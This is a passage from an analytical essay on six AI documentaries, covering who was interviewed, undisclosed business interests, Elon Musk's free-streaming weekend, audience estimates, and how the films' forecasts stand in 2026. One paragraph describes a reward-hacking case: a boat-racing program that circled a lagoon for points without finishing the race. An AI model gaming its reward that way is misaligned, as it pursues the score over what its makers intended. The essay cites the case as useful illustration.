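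| *iHuman* (23) | Philip Alston, Michal Kosinski, Eleonore Pauwels, Stuart Russell, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Max Tegmark, Zeynep Tüfekçi | Yobie Benjamin, Rumman Chowdhury, Ben Goertzel, Hao Li, Silvija Seres, Ilya Sutskever | Lee Fang, Kara Swisher, Spencer Woodman | Věra Jourová (European commissioner), Robert Work (former US defence official), Liz O'Sullivan, Salil Shetty and Ben Wizner (campaigners), Tyler Breisacher and Jack Poulson (former Google employees) |
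| *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (22) | Rodney Brooks, David Chalmers, Andy Clark, Mary Cummings, Oren Etzioni, Marcelo Gleiser, Michal Kosinski, Michael Littman, Stuart Russell, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Noel Sharkey, Max Tegmark, Roman Yampolskiy, Karen Yeung | Grady Booch, Bryan Johnson, Steve Omohundro, Louis Rosenberg, Mark Sagar | Sam Harris, David Malone | James Cameron (film director) |

The cast lists contain mistakes. The list for *Plug & Pray* has Wünsche under two spellings, but it adds four researchers to the eight main participants. The list for *Lo and Behold* has the astronomer Lockman under two names and omits Thrun, whom Mitnick Security describes as a featured interviewee. Cinema Clock's "Joel Sharkey" is almost certainly Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons.

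The table is also incomplete. Ptolemy interviewed more than 70 people besides Kurzweil, but the table includes only 19 of them. For *iHuman*, AllMovie lists 33 roles without names. Ten of these roles match nobody in the table, including roles at Human Rights Watch and at Megvii, a Chinese company that makes face recognition software.

| Occupation | People | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | 45 | 39 | 4 |
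| Company founders and executives | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Journalists and authors | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Entertainers | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Officials, serving or former | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Others | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 118 | 94 | 22 |

Two researchers are in neither of the last two columns. Kurumizawa's first name, Kaoru, is used by both men and women, and Walkowicz uses the pronoun "they".

Almost two thirds of the speakers (75) are researchers or business people, and only eight of these are women. Half the women in the films are in the "others" row, mostly as relatives, patients or local residents. The only two women listed for *Transcendent Man* are Kurzweil's mother and his wife.

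Schei did better, with seven women among her 23 interviewees. She had a particular reason to include women, since her film is partly about who builds AI. In Business Doc Europe's *CPH:DOX. iHuman* (2020), she worries that the young men who program AI have spent most of their lives in front of screens and have a narrow view of the world.

### The ten who appear more than once

Kurzweil is in the first two films and in Paine's. Tegmark, Russell and Kosinski are in all of the last three. Six others appear twice:

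- Gershenfeld, in *Transcendent Man*, and *Plug and Pray*
- Goertzel, in *Transcendent Man*, and *iHuman*
- Ishiguro, in *Plug and Pray*, and *Do You Trust This Computer?*
- Musk and Thrun, in *Lo and Behold*, and *Do You Trust This Computer?*
- Schmidhuber, in *iHuman*, and *We Need to Talk About A.I.*

All ten are men. Directors have good reasons to go back to people like these, who explain things clearly and have already agreed to talk on camera. But the directors of the last three films interviewed some of the same people, so someone who watches all three may wrongly think that three separate investigations reached similar conclusions. Tegmark and Russell aren't fully independent of each other either, because Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute and Russell advised it.

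The same mistake can also appear in more than one film. Kosinski's claim to Paine about a stack of paper reaching the sun, for example, is also in Piroddi's transcript of *iHuman*, a film released more than a year later. Neither director seems to have checked the calculation.

### Who is missing

Neither Nick Bostrom nor Eliezer Yudkowsky is on any of the lists. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and had been warning about AI since before the first of these films. There is a small chance that Bostrom is the unnamed "Philosopher" in AllMovie's list for *iHuman*, but the film's publicity would surely have mentioned someone so closely associated with the subject. MovieMeter's *The full cast of More Human Than Human* lists him in another AI film from 2018, so he was willing to appear in documentaries.

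Their arguments reach viewers anyway through Musk, Russell, Harris and Omohundro. The absence of people who worked full time on AI safety is a bigger loss. Yampolskiy, a professor whose main subject was AI safety, comes closest, and Russell had started a research centre on it at Berkeley. But none of the 118 was on the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind when the films were made.

Paine and Pooley used clips from *The Terminator*, but researchers who were not interviewed could have shown the directors real experiments. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. The video takes seconds to understand and shows a program getting a high score without doing what its makers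 intended.

People harmed by existing AI systems are missing too. The closest are the Catsouras family in *Lo and Behold*, but they were harmed by other people. Strangers emailed them photographs of their daughter's body after she died in a car crash. Apple TV's *Lo and Behold, Reveries of the Connected World* describes such people as victims of cyberbullying. The Sundance Institute's *Lo and Behold Reveries of the Connected World* also mentions "victims of wireless radiation", but in blind tests, people who say this radiation makes them ill can't tell whether a transmitter is on.

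*iHuman* has the strongest material on actual harm, but a human rights researcher describes Xinjiang, and none of the listed interviewees had been detained there. Former detainees had been talking to journalists since 2018, though some feared for relatives at home. Filmmakers could also find people harmed by AI outside Xinjiang. *Coded Bias*, which premiered in January 2020, includes a Houston teacher whom an algorithm had rated badly and a 14-year-old boy whom London police stopped after a false face match.

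Workers are almost as rare among the interviewees. Barrat tells Paine that millions of drivers and data entry clerks will lose their jobs, but Paine interviews no driver or clerk. Nolan, a television writer, explains what unemployment does to people and says it soon "turns into violence". Someone who had lost a job to a machine could have spoken from experience. MaryAnn Johanson says that many people were already working out how to deal with such losses and that the film leaves out their ideas. The two former Google employees in *iHuman* are workers in a sense, but they chose to leave and could probably find other work easily.

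Three of the four officials had worked in American defence or the armed forces. Work had set up Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Schei criticises. Jourová, the commissioner in charge of European data protection law, is the only one who was responsible for regulating technology. Business Doc Europe quotes her asking what Josef Mengele, the doctor who selected prisoners for the gas chambers at Auschwitz, would have done with face recognition. Her question is a powerful reason to regulate it, but viewers don't learn from it what a good law would require. Paine's film would have benefited from an interview with a European regulator like her, who would have corrected Kaplan's claim that no law governs how companies use data.

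### Builders who warn about AI

Vice's review for Motherboard accuses Paine of letting people who build AI warn about it without asking what they are doing to prevent the harm. Its two main examples are Rana el Kaliouby and Sean Gourley. The film's dialogue list suggests three more:

| Speaker | What they say in Paine's film | Their company |
|---|---|---|
| Rana el Kaliouby | Devices could sense when their users are stressed | Affectiva, which measured people's reactions to advertisements |
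| Sean Gourley | Machines will take jobs, and armed forces will start using AI | Primer, whose first customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel |
| Sebastian Thrun | Driverless cars will force Uber and Lyft drivers to find other work | Udacity, which sold online courses in technical skills |
| Scott Phoenix | Google's algorithms are mostly technology from the 1980s | Vicarious, which was developing a different kind of AI |
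| David Ferrucci | A computer will learn to understand within three to five years | Elemental Cognition, which was trying to build one |

El Kaliouby visits a class of six-year-olds, who smile and frown at a camera to see how her software works. One boy says he would use a robot "for scaring people". According to Motherboard, the film never mentions that Affectiva's technology helps companies such as Coca-Cola sell more. This is a serious omission, although Affectiva was also developing software to detect when drivers were tired or distracted.

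Paine hints at a concern about Affectiva's work by having Nolan say, just before the scene there, that manipulating human emotions will be "depressingly easy" for AI. He doesn't ask el Kaliouby about this. The question would have been awkward for her, but it would have let her give the best evidence in her favour. She has since said that Affectiva turned down $40 million in 2011 because the investor wanted to use the technology for surveillance.

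Gourley's case is worse because he warns about the kind of work his own company does. He lists the CIA among the organisations collecting huge amounts of data, and his company, Primer, sold In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, software that helps analysts read such material. He had also worked on algorithms to predict insurgent attacks in Iraq. When he says of AI that "we created it", viewers will probably think he means humanity. Paine might have asked him which uses he would refuse to sell his software for.

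A statement can be true even if the speaker has a commercial interest in it. Phoenix was criticising a much larger competitor, but he was largely right, since the standard method for training neural networks did become popular in the 1980s. Thrun may be right about drivers even though some of them might then pay for his courses. Viewers should still know about these interests, especially when they can't check a forecast, such as Ferrucci's, which was nearly the same as his company's business plan.

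The other films have similar cases:

- Sam Curry, a security expert in *Lo and Behold*, worked for Arbor Networks, which the film's sponsor, NetScout, had bought in 2015.
- Mark Sagar, who made Baby X, had co-founded Soul Machines to sell animated digital people to companies, so Pooley's scenes with the simulated toddler were also good publicity.
- Bryan Johnson, also in Pooley's film, ran Kernel, a company developing devices that connect brains to computers.
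- Rodney Brooks, who told people not to worry, had founded the company that made Baxter, the factory robot in Paine's film.

The charge applies least to *iHuman*. Schei asks Schmidhuber whether he feels responsible, and she includes people who left Google over its projects. Kosinski recalls journalists asking how he felt about "electing Trump", and says he supposes he has to live with the blame. But even Schei doesn't seem to have asked Sutskever why OpenAI was racing to build something he thought could create permanent dictatorships.

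In the filmmakers' defence, they needed these people to agree to interviews. Google and Facebook refused to comment for *iHuman*, and a director known for hostile questions would have received more refusals. Taylor called Schei's access impressive. The speakers also knew things that outsiders didn't. Weizenbaum's criticism carries weight because he wrote ELIZA, and Russell had little to gain by telling his own field that its usual way of giving machines goals was dangerous.

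This explains why a director might ask gentle questions, but not why the finished film doesn't identify the speakers' customers. In his statement for *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Paine writes that he wanted to explore the risks of AI and asks, "Who is managing them?" Several of the people managing those risks were in his film. A caption under Gourley's name could have mentioned In-Q-Tel without lengthening the 78-minute film, and Paine could have added it long after the interview.

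## How many people saw the films, and the weekend Elon Musk paid for

Only one of the six films, *Do You Trust This Computer?*, has a claimed audience in the millions. Elon Musk, who is interviewed in it, paid for anyone in the world to stream it free for a weekend in April 2018, then reported 5 million views. The evidence for the other films' audiences is a mix of box office records, a producer's recollections and website ratings.

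### The free weekend

The film premiered in Los Angeles on the evening of Thursday 5 April, with Musk in the audience. Afterwards the companies behind it announced that he would pay for free streaming from the film's website, starting at midnight, while the film also played at a cinema in Santa Monica. The announcement, which BroadwayWorld published, quotes Musk as saying he was "paying for it to be seen to the world for free", but doesn't include the amount he paid.

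Brown reports in *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie* that Musk posted a link on Friday morning to his 21 million Twitter followers. Musk wrote that nothing would affect humanity's future more than "digital super-intelligence". *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) also reports a second post, in which Musk quoted the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*: "You are my creator, but I am your master".

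Sources disagree about when the offer ended. The announcement gives Saturday at midnight, but Musk's post and GeekWire both give Sunday night. Sunday is almost certainly right, because Valdosta State University's blog post *Elon Musk Wants You to Watch ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’* (2018), dated Sunday 8 April, describes the film as still free "until later tonight". Somebody probably extended the offer by a day between the announcement and Musk's post. At least one person on the fast.ai forum, a discussion site for people learning to build AI, started the film, planned to finish it later and missed the deadline.

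### Five million views

On Saturday Musk tweeted that the film had reached 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018). The timing is plausible, since 36 hours after Thursday midnight is noon on Saturday. No independent count is known. The film streamed from its own website, so the figure presumably came from the people who ran the site.

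The number is technically possible, because large video services could handle that much traffic in 2018. It works out to about 39 starts a second, or an average of about 180,000 people watching at once if everyone had watched all 78 minutes.

It is also about one view for every four of Musk's followers, which is surprisingly high, because most followers never see any one post and most who see it don't click the link. News coverage and other people's posts may have brought in the rest, or the site may have counted people who opened the page and left. Websites define a view in different ways, and Facebook at the time counted one after three seconds. Musk didn't explain what his number meant.

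A view means only that someone started the film. One Slashdot commenter's stream froze at about nine minutes, and if they reloaded the page, the site may have counted them twice before they had seen an eighth of the film. The forum user who ran out of time also added at least one view.

To get from views to complete viewings, divide the views by the average number of starts per person, then multiply by the share of people who finished. Nobody has published either number for this film, so the ones below are invented:

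| Assumptions | Starts per person | People who started | Share who finished | Complete viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.25 | 4,000,000 | 50% | 2,000,000 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2,500,000 | 20% | 500,000 |
| Severe | 2.5 | 2,000,000 | 5% | 100,000 |

The highest result is 20 times the lowest, and all three are compatible with Musk's figure. Most of the difference comes from the share of viewers who finished the film, which film publicity almost never includes. The true audience could be larger than the table suggests, because a family watching on one screen counts as one view and Musk's figure leaves out the last day and a half of the free period.

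For comparison, the most successful documentary in American cinemas that year, *Won't You Be My Neighbor?*, sold about 2.5 million tickets, according to The Numbers' *Box Office Performance for Documentary Movies in 2018*. The figure for Paine's film is twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable, because people who have paid about $9 for a seat usually stay to the end. Paine's film would have come second that year, ahead of *RBG*, on the generous assumptions, but would have had fewer viewers than the seventh-placed film, a documentary about pandas, on the moderate ones.

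But very few documentaries come close to that list. Fortune (2019) reports that all documentaries in cinemas grossed $127 million in 2018, which is roughly 14 million tickets, and that 19 cinemas is a lot for a documentary's opening day. Even 100,000 complete viewings in a day and a half would have been an excellent result for a film that Paine distributed himself.

### Why Musk paid

Musk had business interests in several of the film's subjects:

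- **Tesla** was using machine learning to develop self-driving cars. Two weeks before the premiere, a driver in California died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier. Eric Horvitz's hopes for safer automated driving suited Tesla, but Musk himself mostly talks in the film about superintelligence, which Tesla didn't sell.
- **Neuralink**, which Musk had presented to the public a year earlier, was developing implants to connect brains to computers. He says in the film that people must merge with AI or be left behind, so he was recommending the kind of product his own company hoped to sell.
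- **OpenAI** had announced in February that Musk was leaving its board, because Tesla's growing work on AI could create a conflict of interest. OpenAI later published an email from that month in which he argued that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google. Cinetic Media and Papercut Films introduced another of Paine's speakers, Shivon Zilis, as a director at OpenAI, and she also worked for Musk at Tesla and Neuralink.
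- **DeepMind**, which belongs to Google, was the main rival of OpenAI. It is also the only laboratory that Musk singles out in the film, where he makes the false claim that its AI has administrator-level access to Google's servers.

Musk had also praised Paine's *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, and Paine's next film, *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011), followed Musk through Tesla's difficult early years. Musk therefore had reason to trust Paine, who also had reason to feel grateful to the man he was interviewing about a controversial subject.

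The case for seeing the weekend as a public service is fairly good. Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, before Neuralink existed, and in 2015 he gave $10 million for research on making AI safe. He had also called for regulation, which would have applied to Tesla too. If he had only wanted to advertise his companies, he could have bought advertisements, which wouldn't have featured 25 other speakers.

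There is also a good case that Musk was promoting himself. Nerdist described him as "turning up the volume of his message" by sponsoring a film he was in. Whatever his motives, he paid to send millions of people a film that accuses a competitor, and nobody in the film answers the accusation. A Slashdot commenter argued that Musk must be something of an expert on AI because he had produced the documentary and interviewed every big name in the field. Musk had done neither, but the comment shows how easily people can mistake a film's sponsor for its maker.

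I think Musk was probably sincere, but I think this matters less than it seems, because people often believe things that are good for their business and their arguments still need checking. At least he was open about paying, unlike the interviewees whose customers Paine never identifies.

There is also no evidence that Musk influenced the editing. According to the announcement, he paid for access to a finished film, whereas NetScout paid for *Lo and Behold* before Herzog had shot it. A sponsor who pays after a film is finished is too late to change its content but still influences which films people see. If Paine had made an equally good documentary about the risks of Tesla's Autopilot, Musk would have had little reason to pay for people to watch it free for a weekend.

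### One line in the headlines

Much of the press coverage centred on Musk's warning about an "immortal dictator", which takes up a few seconds near the end of the film. GeekWire called it "the money quote". Ducharme put it in her third paragraph, and Slashdot included it in a summary of a few sentences. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted a story whose headline said we will all serve under "an immortal ROBOT DICTATOR", which turns a warning about a possibility into a prediction.

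The reports also differed on who the dictator would be. In Ducharme's version it is anyone who develops a superintelligence and uses it to take over the world, while in GeekWire's it is the computer itself, if it is evil. Musk's wording allows both readings, but each article gave only one.

Paine's main worry was autonomous weapons, which neither GeekWire nor Ducharme mentions. Brown instead connected the film with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which was closer to the subject of much of the film. Still, the coverage probably helped Paine more than it hurt him, because readers who clicked because of the robot dictator also got the material on the surgeons, the submarines and Stuart Russell.

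### Transcendent Man on tour and on television

Seven years earlier, the Ptolemys had used a famous man to sell their documentary *Transcendent Man*. Its 2011 tour can't have reached many people directly. Ptolemaic Productions announced eight days of screenings in six cities between 3 February and 5 April, at venues that included a synagogue in Washington and the IMAX cinema at London's Science Museum. If 400 people had attended each day, the total would have been 3,200.

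The tour's main value was publicity. Kurzweil and Barry Ptolemy discussed the film on Charlie Rose's interview programme on 18 March 2011. Felicia Ptolemy also lists appearances with Stephen Colbert, Jimmy Kimmel and Bill Maher, and recalls that *Time* ran a cover story on Kurzweil and the singularity in the week of the New York screening. She saw sales rise each time one of these appeared.

According to her, the film entered the top 20 of all films on iTunes in its first week and ranked second among documentaries for 13 weeks. A high rank doesn't require enormous sales, though. She writes that a later two-week, 99-cent offer more than quadrupled downloads and brought in "thousands" of sales. If that means fewer than 10,000, the film had been selling fewer than 2,500 copies every two weeks before the offer.

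Her strongest evidence comes from Netflix, where more than 100,000 people rated the film within 90 days. Ratings are better evidence of viewing than starts are, because most people who give up after two minutes don't leave a rating. Netflix let people rate films they had seen elsewhere or hadn't seen at all, but many others must have watched without leaving a rating, so the audience was probably well over 100,000.

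In August 2011 the Ptolemys staged *Transcendent Man Live*, a discussion at Lincoln Center in New York broadcast to more than 500 cinemas in 49 states. Musk made a special appearance, so he helped publicise both the most optimistic of these films and one of the most alarming. Felicia Ptolemy reports 40 million impressions for the trailer but no attendance figure for the event. She says DVD sales on Amazon rose by 800 per cent that day but doesn't give the usual number, so the rise could have been from 10 copies to 90.

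The producer gave these figures while describing her own success to other filmmakers, so she had a reason to choose flattering ones. The DVD's appeal has some independent support, since Video Librarian, which reviews films for libraries, "highly recommended" it for college and public libraries.

### Tickets, broadcasts and classrooms

*Lo and Behold* has the best-documented cinema run because it had an ordinary commercial release. The Numbers' *Lo And Behold, Reveries Of The Connected World (2016)* lists a gross of $594,912 in the United States and Canada and $1,041,280 worldwide. The film opened in 39 cinemas, played in at most 51 at once, and ran for 13 weeks. At that year's average American ticket price of $8.65, the domestic gross equals about 69,000 tickets.

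The European Audiovisual Observatory, which collects cinema statistics, counts another 56,249 tickets. Italians bought 24,195 of these, nearly twice as many as the British. The 2,182 sold in Slovenia were about one for every thousand inhabitants, a much higher rate than in Italy. The two sources agree well where they can be compared. Dividing the British gross by the British admissions gives about $10 a ticket, a realistic price.

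Herzog's film therefore sold roughly 125,000 tickets in North America and Europe. Magnolia released it on home video the same day it opened in American cinemas, so the total audience was larger, perhaps much larger.

The same European Audiovisual Observatory database lists 53 admissions in total for *Plug & Pray*, including 38 in Latvia and three in Germany. The total is misleading because the count begins in 2011, and the film was released in Germany in November 2010. It therefore leaves out the weeks when most Germans who saw the film in a cinema would have gone.

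The Numbers' *Do You Trust This Computer? (2018)* lists no box office figure for Paine's film. The streaming service Plex lists $80,105 for *iHuman* without a source. At about $9 a ticket, that would be around 9,000 people.

Television probably mattered much more to *iHuman*, whose broadcasters included Norway's NRK, according to IDFA. If only one per cent of Norway's 5.4 million people had watched a single broadcast, that would be 54,000 viewers, six times the cinema audience estimated from Plex's figure. The same reasoning applies to *Plug and Pray*, which Bayerischer Rundfunk co-produced. A small box office is therefore very weak evidence of how many people watched a film backed by broadcasters.

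Schools and universities are another audience that box office figures miss. ROCO Films offers Paine's film to institutions under several licences, including classroom DVDs, single screenings, and links that work for 72 hours. Pepperdine University in California includes the film in a library guide. An institution with a licence might show the film to 300 students every year or to none, so estimating this audience would require viewing records from the libraries.

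Audiences for films sold mainly through online shops are especially hard to measure because the shops seldom publish sales. No audience figure is known for *We Need to Talk About A.I.*, which came out online in April 2020. It may have benefited from the lockdowns, which kept many people at home, but other films sold online would probably have benefited too.

### What review counts measure

Another rough measure is the number of critics' reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes, which has 144 for *Lo and Behold*, about 13 for *Do You Trust This Computer?* and four for *iHuman*. Herzog's film received about 11 times as many reviews as Paine's, although Paine's may have had several times as many viewers in one weekend.

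The number of reviews a film gets depends mostly on how it reaches critics. Herzog was a world-famous director, his film premiered at Sundance, and Magnolia had a publicity department and released the film in several dozen cinemas. Paine's film went online within hours of its premiere, so editors had little time to assign a reviewer, and readers had little need for a review because they could watch the film for free.

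The site doesn't list every review either. Its four reviews of *iHuman* don't include those by Camden Ferrell, Carsten Knox and Meredith Taylor. One of the four dates from July 2024, more than four years after the premiere, so the count can also grow when a subject becomes fashionable.

The numbers are still useful for judging how likely a film's mistakes were to be caught, since 144 critics are more likely to notice one than four are. Very few reviewers, for instance, were in a position to question Schei's inflated figures for Chinese investment in AI when they reached viewers.

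### Did the films change anyone's mind?

Asking viewers what they think isn't enough to measure a film's effect on their opinions. Suppose 70 per cent of those who watched Paine's film that weekend considered AI dangerous, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. The film might have caused none of the difference, because people who follow Musk and click on a link about superintelligence are probably already more worried than average.

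A researcher could measure a film's effect on its viewers by choosing at random whom to invite. For example, the researcher could offer a free viewing to 1,000 people out of 2,000 and question everyone a month later. If half of those invited watch the film, and the invited group ends up five percentage points more worried than the other, then the film made its viewers about ten points more worried on average, because the whole difference has to come from the half who watched. Musk's offer was open to everybody, so it left no comparison group.

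Research on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's documentary about climate change, gives some idea of what to expect. In a 2010 study, the psychologist Jessica Nolan found that watching it increased people's knowledge, concern and willingness to cut their emissions, but that this willingness didn't necessarily lead them to act. In *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen found that purchases of carbon offsets (payments to reduce emissions elsewhere) rose by about 50 per cent in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film, relative to other areas, in the two months after its release. He found little evidence that the effect lasted.

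The evidence of how people reacted to Paine's film is only anecdotal. The Slashdot story drew 185 comments, mostly arguments about AI that rarely addressed anything in the film. One commenter dismissed it as fearmongering and said that most experts didn't expect AGI soon. Another said they would rather live under an immortal AI than under "a hypocritical moralizing human". The commenters seem to have already held these opinions. Paine wanted to get people talking, and in that sense he succeeded, though Slashdot's readers were technology enthusiasts who would have talked about AI anyway.

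The AI films may also have changed behaviour less than Gore's film did, because viewers who had just learned about superintelligence had nothing comparable to a carbon offset to buy. People who saw Gore's film could buy an offset the same evening, and Jacobsen could count those purchases.

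## What the films predicted and how it stands in 2026

People in the six films make many predictions, but few have a date or a clear test. Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction that AI will spread through space, for instance, would still hold if it took a million years. The eight forecasts below are among the easiest to check, although some speakers might object to the tests in the third column.

| Forecast | Speaker and film | What would count as true | December 2026 |
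|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as intelligent as people by 2029 | Ray Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man* | A machine passes a long Turing test | Open, and far more plausible than in 2009 |
| Combat robots and drones ready for wide use by 2030 | Military planners, *Plug and Pray* | Armies use both in large numbers | True of drones, partly true of ground robots |
| Robots beat the football world champions by 2050 | Carnegie Mellon researchers, *Lo and Behold* | Humanoid robots win under FIFA's rules | Open, with a long way to go |
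| Driverless cars never repeat one another's mistakes | Sebastian Thrun, *Lo and Behold* | One car's error never happens again in the fleet | False |
| Driverless cars replace Uber and Lyft drivers | Sebastian Thrun, *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Most such drivers lose their work | Only just beginning |
| A machine learns to understand within three to five years | David Ferrucci, *Do You Trust This Computer?* | It answers unfamiliar questions about everyday life as well as people do | Largely true, by a method he criticised |
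| Reading images may not last as a 40-year career | Andrew Ng, *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Hospitals stop employing doctors only to read images before about 2058 | Open, but demand for radiologists has grown |
| Bad actors use AI to manipulate elections | Tim Urban, *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Clear cases of people trying | True, with little sign that it decides results |

### Human-level AI by 2029

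Writers on *Transcendent Man* disagreed about what Kurzweil had predicted for 2029. IDFA described it as the year when computers would be as intelligent as people. Michael Shermer, in a review that also appeared on Skepticblog as *The Immortalist* (2011), thought Kurzweil meant that people would by then have the science and technology to live forever. AllMovie described 2029 as the date by which people would have to merge with machines to keep up.

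Kurzweil's forecast holds up best in IDFA's version. Doctors are nowhere near ending ageing, and only 12 people worldwide had brain implants from Musk's company Neuralink as of September 2025, according to the company.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people.

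Machines can already pass easier versions of the test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked by text with a person and a program for five minutes. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Two hours would give a judge far more chances to identify the program, for example by teaching it a new game. A machine much cleverer than people would also have to hide its abilities to pass, because instantly multiplying two ten-digit numbers would reveal that it wasn't human.

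Other people's forecasts for human-level AI now range from before 2028 to the middle of the century, partly because they are forecasting different things:

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people can | 65% chance before 2028 (estimate of November 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
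| Median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes this century |
| Median superforecaster on the same panel | The same | 2047, if it comes this century |

Legg's 65 per cent is a provisional estimate from 25 November 2026, reported in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. In an earlier interview with Hannah Fry, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. He also proposed a two-stage check. The system would first have to pass tests of all the mental tasks people typically manage. Teams with full access to it would then search for a weakness, and it would qualify only if they found none after months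 of trying.

Hassabis sets a higher standard. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have done that, so a machine could match nearly everyone and still fail. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that earlier in 2026 Hassabis had estimated three to five years for AGI.

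Under the panel's definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the AI must also beat those professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. An AI that did every office job better than the staff but at ten times the cost wouldn't count. The panellists were forecasting when most of them would agree that such a system existed, which might be some time after somebody built it.

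The date of 2050 is also less optimistic than it looks, because it assumes that this kind of AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80 per cent chance. Half of that chance falls by 2050, so the answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then, reaching 50 per cent only in the later 2050s.

The panel may be too cautious, however. In April and May 2026, its experts forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

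Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years slipped by the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035. But Todd's period was short, and a pattern found in forecasts of a few months might not hold for forecasts of several years.

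Other definitions fall between these. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI with a well-educated adult, a higher standard than Legg's typical person but lower than the panel's top professionals. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, says that businesses promise AGI within months by using a very low standard, and that this misleads even school pupils choosing what to study.

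By Legg's definition, Kurzweil's prediction may come true a year or two before his date. By the panel's definition, his date is probably about two decades too early. Even if the date is right, his main reason for it was wrong, because he expected engineers to succeed by studying the brain.

### A machine that learns to understand

David Ferrucci, who led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, says in Paine's film that a system able to "autonomously learn how to understand" will appear in three to five years. Counting from the premiere, that is April 2021 to April 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March, so the timing was right if understanding means giving sensible answers to unfamiliar questions. GPT-4 could explain, for example, why an umbrella left in the car won't keep its owner dry.

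Ferrucci complains in the film that most language AI analyses how words appear in the context of other words and doesn't build logical models of the world. Surprisingly, ChatGPT came from training a very large network to predict the next word, which is much closer to the approach he criticised.

He also expected the machine to learn in a way "not unlike" the human mind, and that part hasn't come true. A child learns to talk from tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. Weizenbaum would probably have denied that such a program understands anything.

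In the same film, Musk says "We have five years" and adds that he is 100 per cent certain digital superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime. If he meant that it would arrive within five years, he was wrong, since it had not arrived by April 2023. But Paine cuts to him straight after Max Tegmark says that research on keeping AI beneficial should start today, so Musk may have meant the time left to prepare. According to Papercut Films' dialogue list, nobody in the film asks him which he meant.

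### Cars and their drivers

Kurzweil admitted in 2011 that driverless cars were late. They now operate mostly as taxis in certain cities. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that Thrun once led, gave more than 14 million rides in 2025, about as many trips as Uber's drivers and couriers completed every nine hours. James Barrat told Paine that America's four million professional drivers would be unemployed "soon", but the country still had about two million drivers of heavy lorries alone in 2024.

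The safety forecasts have done better. In Paine's film, Eric Horvitz hopes that automation could almost eliminate accidents. Waymo reported that over 127 million miles, its cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo had some choice over how to make the comparison, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

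Thrun's claim that a fleet of self-driving cars never makes the same mistake twice has proved false. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo changed the software, but the cars did it again, and the company issued a recall in December.

### Reading scans for 40 years

Andrew Ng is more careful than most of the film's speakers. He says only that anyone "planning for a 40 year career in radiology just reading images" could face a challenge. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had gone much further, saying people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, or ten at most.

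Ten years later, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent over the decade. In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about analysing images.

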